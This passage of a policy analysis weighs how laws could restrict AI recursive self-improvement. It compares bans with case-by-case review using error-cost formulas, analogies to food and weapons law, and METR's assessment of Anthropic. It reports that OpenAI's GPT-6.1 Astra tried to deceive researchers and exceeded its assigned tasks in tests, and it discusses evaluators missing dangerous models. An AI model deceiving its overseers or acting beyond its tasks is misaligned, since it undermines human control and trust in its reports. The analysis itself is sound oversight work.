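Under AB 1, this classification leads to duties rather than a prohibition. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. That timing suits self-improvement, since a model can start work on its successor long before any customer sees it. The state would also assign on-site evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million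 a year on frontier research. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident.

A definition can be much looser when it triggers an assessment than when it triggers a ban. If AB 1 covered every AI contribution to a successor, as in the contribution ban, developers would have more to assess but could go on using code completion. If it covered only closed loops, the agent team with a signature at the end would fall outside it, though the evaluators might still notice and report what the team was doing. In a criminal prohibition, the broad definition would stop most of the research, and the narrow one would allow the team's work. Mowshowitz supports the bill expecting its technical problems to be fixed, so the wording may well change before anyone has to comply with it.

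### The Delaney Clause

The United States has long tried something like the contribution ban in its food law. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbade food additives that cause cancer, and in 1960 it passed a similar provision for colourings. If appropriate tests show that a colouring causes cancer in people or animals, the Food and Drug Administration may not approve it, however small the dose.

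In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court had to apply this to two cosmetic dyes. The agency had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. By that estimate, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers if all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used it throughout their lives. The orange dye would most likely have caused none, even if everyone on Earth had used it. The agency approved both dyes because it considered the risks too small to matter legally. The court agreed that the risks were trivial but held that Congress had allowed no exception.

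The clause was defensible when Congress passed it in 1958. Scientists could not tell what dose of a carcinogen was safe, so its supporters reasoned that the only prudent dose was none. Supporters of a ban on AI self-improvement make much the same argument today. But chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces of carcinogens, and toxicologists learned to estimate far smaller risks. The clause therefore applied to more and more products even though no one amended it, and officials could not use the new knowledge to exempt the harmless ones.

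A ban on "any AI contribution" would probably widen in the same way, and faster, because developers are building AI into search engines, text editors and the tools that check code for errors. The ban would cover more ordinary software each year, even if the dangerous part of AI research stayed the same size.

Congress was slow to respond. In 1992 another appeals court held that the clause also applied without exception to certain pesticide residues in processed food. Four years later Congress replaced the rule for pesticide residues with a standard, "reasonable certainty" of no harm, but left the provisions on food additives and colourings in place. In January 2025 the agency relied on those provisions to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused tumours in male rats, though it explained that the mechanism behind the tumours does not occur in humans. Parts of the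 clause are still in force after more than 60 years, so a legislature should not assume that an over-inclusive AI ban will be corrected once the science improves.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The law on chemical weapons had the opposite problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Governments have to declare certain activities with these chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. The schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter.

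The attack was still illegal because the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the schedules. It covers any toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fits that purpose, so it applied to Novichok agents without an update. The gap in the schedules affected inspections, because a laboratory making these agents had no routine duty to declare them as listed chemicals.

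In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to its strictest schedule, the first such addition since the treaty took effect, and the change came into force in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the treaty's inspectorate found traces of a closely related nerve agent that was not on the amended list. Chemists can change a molecule faster than governments can amend a schedule, and AI researchers can change a training method even faster than that.

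The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on a general definition, with no list of banned agents. It bans biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This covers even organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Even a definition this broad doesn't help much if nobody can check compliance.

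The chemical treaty's combination of a general ban and a specific list is the more promising model for AI. A statute could forbid a function, such as removing people from control over the design of successor models, whatever the method used, and list particular techniques that developers must declare. The ban would already cover any new technique that served the forbidden function, and the technique could be added to the list later.

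The legal definition of a chemical weapon works because purpose separates a weapon from an industrial product. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. A test of purpose would not separate careful AI developers from reckless ones, because both want to build a better model and neither intends to lose control of it. An AI statute would have to measure how much control people actually kept, which a research director's signature may not show.

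### Outcomes or precursors

Lawyers and campaigners who want some kind of ban also disagree about what it should prohibit. Many proposals name an outcome, such as AI that could cause human extinction. Some lawyers object that nobody can enforce this, because a prosecutor cannot prove that a model would have caused extinction, and no trial could take place if it did. They want the law to name precursors instead, which are concrete things that an inspector can find before the outcome occurs. These might include a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without help, or a quantity of hardware.

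Their favourite comparison is with nuclear weapons, where governments set limits on things that can be measured rather than waiting to see whether a programme threatens humanity. International inspectors count plutonium in units of 8 kg, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Exporting countries restrict missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the test-ban treaty, which has not yet entered into force, forbids nuclear explosions of any size.

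Physicists knew how much plutonium a bomb needed before anyone wrote the rules for inspectors. No one knows the equivalent quantity for AI, or whether there is one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because they do not know where the danger starts. That is a defensible way to limit a precursor, but it makes the rule heavily over-inclusive from the start.

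Banning a badly chosen precursor can also fail to prevent the harm. The 1994 ban on assault weapons covered certain guns by name, along with other semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had two features from a list that included a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed a feature or two and went on selling rifles that fired the same bullets at the same speed. The law was easy to apply, but many of the listed features had little to do with how many people a gun could kill. Its separate limit of ten rounds on new magazines was much more closely related to that.

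People who prefer to name the outcome reply that a campaign, unlike a statute, has to help voters and heads of government understand what they are trying to avoid, which a list of thresholds will not do. The 1994 law gives this view some support, since its supporters campaigned against "assault weapons" and left the magazine sizes to the drafters. Others favour starting with a deliberately broad ban and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a precise definition uses up the time in which a ban could still work. The Delaney Clause is a reason to doubt that the ban would be narrowed promptly.

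For a criminal law, the lawyers who favour precursors have the stronger argument, because "do not build something that might end humanity" gives no more guidance than "unreasonable risk" did in SB 1047. But a precursor must be plausibly connected to the outcome, and somebody has to keep checking that the connection still holds. The choice between precursors and outcomes matters less under AB 1, because a law that requires assessments can name both.

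### Perplexity as a limit

Graduated limits have the same problems, since they also depend on a measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring what its AI does.

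Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the word that came next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might average one in four, for a perplexity of 4. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Researchers usually work with perplexity's natural logarithm, called the loss, which also falls as models improve. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

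Perplexity is attractive as a precursor because it is a single number that a company can compute soon after pretraining, and scientists can then use it to forecast how strong the model will be. A limit on perplexity would also let a company use as much AI in its research as it liked, as long as the resulting model's perplexity did not fall below the limit. It would therefore allow code completion, but would catch the agent team's new architecture if the resulting model predicted text too well.

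Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy for companies to game, and would push them to do more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards.

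All three drawbacks arise largely because the pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with identical loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research. A company close to the limit could stop pretraining slightly early and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. It would comply with the limit and might end up with a better automated researcher than it would have built without one.

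A limit based on perplexity is easier to game than an ordinary benchmark because companies want their models to look weak. High scores are hard to fake if the test questions stay secret, but it is easy to make a model worse at predicting text. A company could leave out of its training data the kind of writing that appears in the test. It could also divide text into larger tokens, which raises the perplexity per token. A regulator can correct for token size by measuring loss per character. It is harder to prove that a company left out data to make its model look weak, because companies choose their training data for many reasons.

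The limit would also be over-inclusive. It would stop a model that predicted text very well but had never learned to act as an agent, even though such a model could hardly run a research project by itself. This seems a smaller fault, since the model's owner could turn it into an agent with further training.

Kaplan writes that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", and perplexity measures neither oversight nor self-improvement. Pachocki's plan to combine perplexity with other measurements is therefore sensible. Tests of research ability would catch some of what reinforcement learning adds, and figures like Anthropic's 26% would show how much of the work people still lead. But the measurements will sometimes conflict. If a model is within the limit on perplexity but over the limit on research ability, the companies need either a rule fixed in advance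 for which measurement prevails or somebody with the authority to decide.

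## The cost of forbidding safe work and of permitting dangerous work

A ban on a whole class of AI projects stops safe projects along with dangerous ones. A regulator who judges each project individually will probably refuse some safe ones and permit some dangerous ones. Which approach does less damage depends on how often these mistakes happen and how serious they are.

### Easterbrook's presumption

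Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, brought this thinking into antitrust law with *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He wrote that a legal system should minimise the total of three costs: two error costs, which are the harm from bad practices that escape condemnation and the loss of good practices that the law condemns or deters, and the expense of the system.

Easterbrook thought courts should lean towards permission. Most cooperation between businesses is useful, so a court that allows a practice it doesn't understand will rarely do much harm. A monopolist's high prices also attract competitors, who eventually erode a monopoly that a court wrongly permitted. But a practice the Supreme Court has condemned tends to stay condemned, partly because some companies profit from the prohibition and will defend it.

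His numerical example concerns tying, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another. If 5% of these arrangements are harmful and courts get 10% of cases wrong, then out of 1,000 arrangements they would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 useful ones. About two-thirds of the condemned arrangements would be useful.

But that example only counts arrangements, without weighing the good or harm each one does. If each harmful one did a hundred times as much damage as a useful one did good, stopping 45 of them would easily justify losing 95 useful ones. Easterbrook had reasons to think that in antitrust, blocking a useful arrangement does more harm than allowing a harmful one, and according to *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) his view has become deeply embedded in that field. *Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis* argues that antitrust conservatives overstate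 how often courts wrongly condemn a practice and how much this matters, and understate the error of wrongly allowing one. On this view the method is neutral, and the bias comes from what people assume when they use it.

Only some of Easterbrook's assumptions apply to AI. Most AI research is probably harmless, as most business cooperation is. But if people permanently lost control of an AI system, nothing like the arrival of new competitors would correct the mistake. His method is still useful for AI, but his presumption in favour of permission needs a separate argument.

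### Comparing a ban with case-by-case judgement

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), the law professor Eric Posner considers a legislature that does not know whether an action will cause harm, but does know the probability that it will. Following Kaplow's model, he compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of enforcement proceedings multiplied by the expected number of accidents. That comparison concerns the price of making and applying the law. The same legislature could also compare the cost of mistakes, for which it would need five quantities:

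- *p*, the chance that a project is dangerous
- *H*, the harm that a dangerous project does if it goes ahead
- *B*, the benefit of a safe project
- *a*, the share of safe projects that the regulator wrongly refuses
- *b*, the share of dangerous projects that the regulator wrongly permits

If everyone obeys a ban, no dangerous project goes ahead, and the only loss is the benefit of the safe ones, which averages (1 − *p*)*B* per project. Under case-by-case judgement, the average loss is *pbH* from dangerous projects that go ahead plus (1 − *p*)*aB* from safe ones that don't.

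Suppose that one project in twenty is dangerous (*p* = 0.05), a safe project is worth 1 unit, a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, and the regulator wrongly refuses a fifth of the safe projects (*a* = 0.2). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI research. The average loss is then 0.95 units per project under the ban. Under judgement, it is 0.69 units if the regulator permits a tenth of the dangerous projects, but 1.19 if it permits a fifth.

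The two approaches cost the same when

*b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* / (*pH*)

which in this example is 0.152. A regulator who misses fewer than about 15 in every 100 dangerous projects does better than the ban, and one who misses more does worse. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, the break-even point falls to about 0.015, or roughly one dangerous project in 66.

Wrongly refusing safe projects matters much less than wrongly permitting dangerous ones. If the regulator turned away half of the safe projects instead of a fifth, the break-even point at *H* = 100 would fall only from 0.152 to 0.095. This difference is important because a regulator can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the regulator demands stronger evidence, which cuts *b* from 0.2 to 0.05 but raises *a* from 0.2 to 0.5. The cost falls from 1.19 to about 0.73, even though the regulator now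 refuses half of all safe work.

A regulator who refused every project would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the same as a perfectly obeyed ban. So a regulator with full power to refuse can always do at least as well as the ban if she uses that power well. Preferring a ban on grounds of error cost requires a reason to think she won't, such as that she might trust her tests too much or give in to pressure from the companies.

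### When dangerous projects escape the ban

Some dangerous projects will escape any ban, because developers can hide them, move them abroad or design them to fall just outside the wording. Let *e* be the share that escapes. The cost of the ban becomes (1 − *p*)*B* + *peH*, and the break-even value of *b* rises by *e*.

If a tenth of dangerous projects escape the ban, it costs 1.45 at *H* = 100, and the regulator can miss up to about 25% of dangerous projects before doing worse. At *H* = 1,000 the ban costs 5.95 and the break-even point falls to about 11.5%, of which 10 percentage points are due to the escapes. As the harm grows, the lost benefits matter less and the choice depends more on which approach lets fewer dangerous projects through. For a fair comparison, *b*, the share of dangerous projects the regulator misses, has to include projects that never came before it. A secret project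 that would evade both a ban and a licensing agency adds the same cost to both.

A legislature can also deliberately exempt some projects by narrowing the ban. Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects are large, and 48 of the 50 dangerous projects are among them. A ban on large projects alone would stop 152 safe projects and allow two dangerous ones. At *H* = 100, its total cost would be 352 units, compared with 950 for a ban on everything and 690 for a regulator who judged every project with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. But at *H* = 1,000, the two dangerous projects it allowed would raise its cost to 2,152, more than twice that of the full ban. Narrowing a ban is therefore a good idea when its scope closely matches the set of dangerous projects and the harm is moderate. Those who fear an enormous harm have a reason to accept a very broad ban, even if it stops many safe projects.

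### How often evaluators are wrong

The comparison depends heavily on *b*, but regulators learn very little about their mistakes. They never find out whether a project they refused would have been safe. If a project they permitted was dangerous, they find out only if it does harm and somebody notices.

They could learn more by building dangerous models on purpose and seeing whether evaluators catch them. Evaluators would have to catch 19 in a row to establish with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 15.2% of such models. For the lower break-even point of 1.5%, they would have to catch nearly 200. The test models would also have to resemble the dangerous models that companies might really produce, which is hard to ensure.

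Nobody appears to have done this on close to that scale for automated research. Ginns and colleagues tried their proposed oversight system on five theoretical incidents, based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in real experiments. The system stopped three of them before they took effect, which would imply a miss rate of 40%. But even if the incidents had been a random sample, five cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

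### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence is better on how well outsiders can measure the progress of automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment of Anthropic that it published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

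The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was about two, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

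METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The assessment measured speed, which Anthropic uses as a threshold in its safety policy, although fast research is not necessarily dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the July 2026 version a developer crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra,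 who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

If a law used the same threshold, a regulator would have had to apply a limit of 2 to an estimate of 1.9, when the true figure might have been 1.5 or 2.8. Competent and honest officials could have decided either way. Anthropic seems to have been unsure too. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in a private version of the same report that the true figure might exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

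A developer can also cross a warning threshold without creating much danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator who stopped all work at that threshold might therefore have stopped safe work. Waiting for clearer evidence would have been right in July, but it might be wrong for the next model.

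A public regulator might do better than METR could. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and, midway through the project, dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A regulator with legal powers could insist on that check. But better access would not remove the uncertainty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

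### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests led it to decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

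This is good evidence that tests can detect some kinds of misbehaviour and that a company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. It shows little about either error rate. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done serious harm, so the decision may have stopped a dangerous model or a fairly safe one. One refusal also doesn't show how many equally deceptive models have passed. OpenAI was deciding whether to offer the model to customers, but for self-improvement, whether to use it internally matters more.

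### Whether tests would show a jump in advance

A regulator's past record would also be a poor guide if abilities rose suddenly. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August conclusions about automated research because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate". A test saturates when models do so well on it that further improvement barely raises their scores. A test that separated last year's models well may therefore be nearly useless for this year's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If so, *b* will tend to rise as models improve, even if officials are as careful as before.

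Surveying the people who use the models doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) found in a May review that Anthropic's February report on the risk did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. An evaluator who watches only for full automation could miss this acceleration.

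Forecasters did not do much better. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A regulator who saw only public models would have noticed it later.

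All this makes it hard to believe that any regulator could now show a miss rate below 1.5%, the level the example requires at *H* = 1,000, although it doesn't give a value for *b*. A rate below 15% is more plausible, but nobody has shown that either.

### What the calculation leaves out

People disagree widely about the value of *p* in the formula, so the table gives the break-even value of *b* for different values of *p* and *H*. The benefit of a safe project is still 1, and *a* is still 0.2.

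| Chance that a project is dangerous | Break-even *b* at *H* = 100 | Break-even *b* at *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.079 |
| 5% | 0.152 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.032 | 0.003 |

At *H* = 100, someone who thinks that 1% of projects are dangerous should prefer even a regulator who misses three-quarters of the dangerous projects to a ban. Someone who thinks that 20% are dangerous should prefer a ban unless the regulator misses no more than about 3% of them. These two people could agree about everything else, including how good the regulator is, and still disagree about whether to have a ban.

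A legislature can still use the calculation when it is uncertain about *p*. If it thought 1% and 9% equally likely, it could use the average, 5%, as long as the other quantities stayed the same. The source of any of these figures is less clear. Posner asks why a legislature should know enough to choose between a rule and a standard but not enough to settle the content of the law itself. If it holds hearings to find out, it must first decide whether hearings are worth the cost, and perhaps hold hearings about that, which he calls an infinite regress.

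Part of Posner's objection can be answered here. An insurer can know roughly how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones, and a legislature could likewise estimate *p* reasonably well without being able to identify the dangerous projects. But insurers have records of millions of drivers, whereas a legislature's figure for closed-loop AI research would be mostly guesswork. Posner does not think the regress defeats economic analysis, and he accepts that such models can usefully draw attention to what matters, which is probably the most one should ask of this model.

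The error rates may also change quickly. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and since compute has not been growing faster, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries go first, though she stresses that it is very uncertain. A regulator that reviewed projects no faster than it did a year ago would then have far more work to judge, and the error rates measured on old projects might not apply to new ones.

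The formula also treats each project separately. Suppose that 20 dangerous projects come before a regulator with *b* = 0.1. If its mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one project gets through. If it judges all 20 by the same flawed test, there is a 10% chance that they all get through and a 90% chance that none does. The average is two projects in both cases, so the formula gives the same result. A society that could recover from two accidents but not from twenty should worry much more about the shared flaw. If a single accident would be fatal, the shared flaw is better than independent mistakes, because it leaves a 90% chance of no accident.

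The formula adds up the losses from different projects. This makes sense for ordinary accidents, but it overstates the total harm if the result is a permanent loss of human control, which can happen only once. With *p* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1, each project that comes before the regulator has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and going ahead. Over 200 projects, the chance that this happens at least once is about 63%. A permanent loss of control would also end the benefits of all later projects, so *H* has to include those lost benefits.

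### Harm without a limit

Many supporters of prohibition would reject any finite value for *H*. As the harm grows, the break-even value of *b* approaches zero. When the harm is a million units, the break-even value is about one in 66,000, and no regulator could demonstrate such accuracy. If the possible harm is unlimited, even a very small chance of permitting it outweighs any finite benefit, so only a regulator who never made a mistake would be acceptable.

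A strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid self-improvement until its developers proved it safe. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is weaker. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That would justify acting on self-improvement before anyone can prove it is dangerous, but it leaves open whether the action should be a ban.

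Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle rules out every option, because every option carries risks. Requiring years of testing for a new drug protects patients if the drug is dangerous, but if it is good, patients may die waiting for it. A principle that forbids any serious risk therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one risk and ignore the others.

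A ban on AI self-improvement could likewise increase the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. It might delay research on how to keep control of AI, or leave the field to less careful developers. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe that the ban adds per project. The probability of catastrophe is then *pb* under case-by-case judgement and *pe* + *q* under the ban. *H* multiplies both figures, so its size no longer helps to decide between them. With *p* = 0.05, *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.04, the ban is safer only if *q* is below 0.3%, and nobody knows whether it is.

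Sunstein still accepted precaution against catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For those, he was willing to choose the option with the least bad worst case, while also weighing its drawbacks. This approach would favour a ban if the worst the ban could do was delay some valuable research. It would not settle the matter for someone who thinks a ban could also end in a permanent loss of control, because the two worst cases would then be equally bad.

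## The cost of writing, following and enforcing each kind of law

Easterbrook's method includes the expense of the legal system as well as the two kinds of error. Somebody has to write the law, companies have to find out what it requires, and officials have to detect and prove breaches. These costs are tiny next to a permanent loss of human control, so they can hardly settle whether to restrict AI self-improvement. They matter more for choosing between restrictions, because a limit does little good if an agency cannot write it in time or prove a breach.

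### When a rule pays for itself

Lawyers had long known that precise laws take more work to write. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Richard Posner examined the newer idea of choosing the degree of precision that costs least overall. Kaplow developed the comparison between rules and standards in 1992.

A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out answers for situations that may never arise. A standard usually costs more each time someone asks for advice or a case comes to a decision, because the lawyer or judge has to work out the answer then. The rule is cheaper overall when

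*N*(*A* + *rJ*) > *D*

where *N* is the number of acts the law covers, *A* is the saving in advice per act, *r* is the share of acts that lead to a decided case, *J* is the saving per case, and *D* is the extra cost of drafting.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule on AI-run training would cost $40 million more to draft than a general duty of care, mostly for expert studies and hearings. The rule saves a company $200,000 in advice on each new model. One model in ten leads to a decision by a regulator or court, and the rule makes each decision $2 million cheaper. The average saving is $400,000 per model, half from advice and half from decisions, so the savings equal the extra drafting cost after 100 models.

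If the industry produces 15 major models a year, it takes nearly seven years to produce 100. Because the drafting cost comes before the savings, discounting those savings at 5% a year extends the time needed to recover it to more than eight years.

The formula leaves out some advantages of rules. Korobkin notes that disputes go to court mainly when the two sides expect different results, so a clear rule should lead to more settlements as well as cheaper trials. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them. A company that skips expensive advice about a standard will have to guess what the standard requires.

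But some standards are easy to follow. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law requires "reasonable" conduct, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law requires only that the practice be normal in the trade, the manufacturer can look at what its competitors do. A duty to follow normal industry practice would be similarly easy for AI companies to meet, but it would permit any dangerous practice that all the large developers had adopted.

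### What counts as one act

The result changes a great deal if the law regulates training runs instead of major models. Suppose developers carry out 2,000 training runs a year that are large enough to count.

| What the law regulates | Acts per year | Saving per act | Acts needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major models | 15 | $400,000 | 100 | 6.7 years |
| Training runs, with the same saving | 2,000 | $400,000 | 100 | 18 days |
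| Training runs, with a small saving | 2,000 | $2,200 | About 18,200 | 9.1 years |

The second row overstates the rule's savings because it assumes that a company would pay lawyers an extra $200,000 for each of hundreds of similar runs. A company would get one opinion and reuse it. The third row therefore assumes a saving of only $2,000 in advice per run, and one decided case for every 10,000 runs. On those assumptions, the rule takes longer to recover its cost than it did with major models. The result depends on how often the law raises a question that somebody has to pay to answer, and a smaller unit doesn't necessarily raise more of them.

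The unit a law regulates also affects how much work it takes to comply, even once a company knows what the law requires. If agents run 4,000 experiments in three weeks and an engineer must spend ten minutes approving each one, the approvals take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Approving the whole project once might take an afternoon. A legislature that regulates single runs because a rule seems to require little work per act could therefore create far more work overall.

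The comparison also assumes that the rule lasts. If new methods make it obsolete after two years, it will have covered 30 major models and saved $12 million, less than a third of its drafting cost. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that costs too much to be worth installing one year but is worth installing the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it would then need amending, while a duty to take cost-justified precautions could stay as it is. He also thinks standards suit disputes that are rare or differ widely in their facts.

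All this favours standards for judging whether a particular frontier project is safe, since there are few such projects and they change quickly. It favours rules for the routine parts of the law, such as reporting compute. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 15 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. An auditor with the company's logs could check that in a morning and use the same method for every other company.

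### What companies know and regulators do not

The drafter of a rule needs to know what it will cost companies to comply, but the companies usually know this better. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, studied this problem using the capital that banks must hold as an example. A regulator who writes a rule has to estimate the banks' costs beforehand. Under a standard, the banks act first, based on what they expect the regulator to want, and she can learn about their costs from what they do.

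The same model could apply to a requirement that outside monitors watch a company's research agents. Suppose monitoring each company benefits the public by $5 million, but costs some companies $3 million and others $8 million. The regulator has to treat all of them alike. If she writes a rule, she should require monitoring only if she expects more than 60% of the companies to have the lower cost. If her best guess is 50%, she will not require monitoring, even though nearly all the companies may turn out to have the lower cost.

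Under a general duty of care, a regulator can see what companies do before deciding whether to require monitors. Some companies will hire monitors immediately because they expect her to require them later, when adding them would cost more. If most companies do so, she can infer that monitoring is cheap and require it of the rest. The drawback is that some companies will do more than the law turns out to require, and others will have to rebuild what they have already built.

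This works much less well when the companies are few and large. A dominant developer knows that the regulator is watching, so it has a reason to go without monitors and make monitoring look expensive. It can also make correction too expensive to justify. If adding monitors to a finished system costs $6 million instead of $3 million, the cost exceeds the public benefit of $5 million, and a regulator who weighs the two honestly will not order it. The company can foresee this from the start. A rule avoids the problem because it commits the regulator before the company acts.

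Frontier AI is closer to this case than to an industry of many small banks. Some safeguards may also be very expensive to add late, for example if a company has to retrain a model. Kotowski and colleagues point out that even when companies behave strategically, regulators can still learn enough from a standard to make it worth using. A regulator can also collect some information without waiting to see what companies do. SB 27, for example, would give California monthly compute reports.

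### How a vague standard changes behaviour

Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that vague laws can make companies too careless as well as too cautious, even when the companies care only about their average profit.

Suppose a company has to decide how many days to let its agents work unattended. Society would want it to stop when another day would add as much expected harm as benefit. If the law drew its line there and everyone knew it, the company would stop at the line. But under a duty to act reasonably, the company knows only the odds of where a court would draw it. If the court finds that the company went too far, the company pays for all the expected harm. At the socially best number of days, the company's net gain from adding another day is

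(1 − *F*)*L′* − *F′L*

Here *L* is the expected harm so far and *L′* is the extra harm from another day. *F* is the chance that a court would find the company liable, and *F′* is how much another day would raise that chance. The company will take too much risk if the result is positive and too little if it is negative.

The first half of the formula is positive because the company may escape liability and so doesn't count all the extra harm. The second half is negative because another day makes the company more likely to have to pay for all the harm, including what it would have risked anyway. Suppose *L* is $10 million, *L′* is $2 million and *F* is 50%. If another day raises the chance of liability by 20 percentage points, the company loses $1 million by adding that day, so it will be too cautious. If another day raises the chance by only 5 points, the company gains $0.5 million, so it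 will take too much risk.

In this example, the company is too careful when a standard leaves a little doubt about where the line is, and careless when the standard could mean almost anything. A new duty to keep the risk from automated research "acceptable" would probably start out closer to the second case. As decisions made the duty clearer, companies might become too careful.

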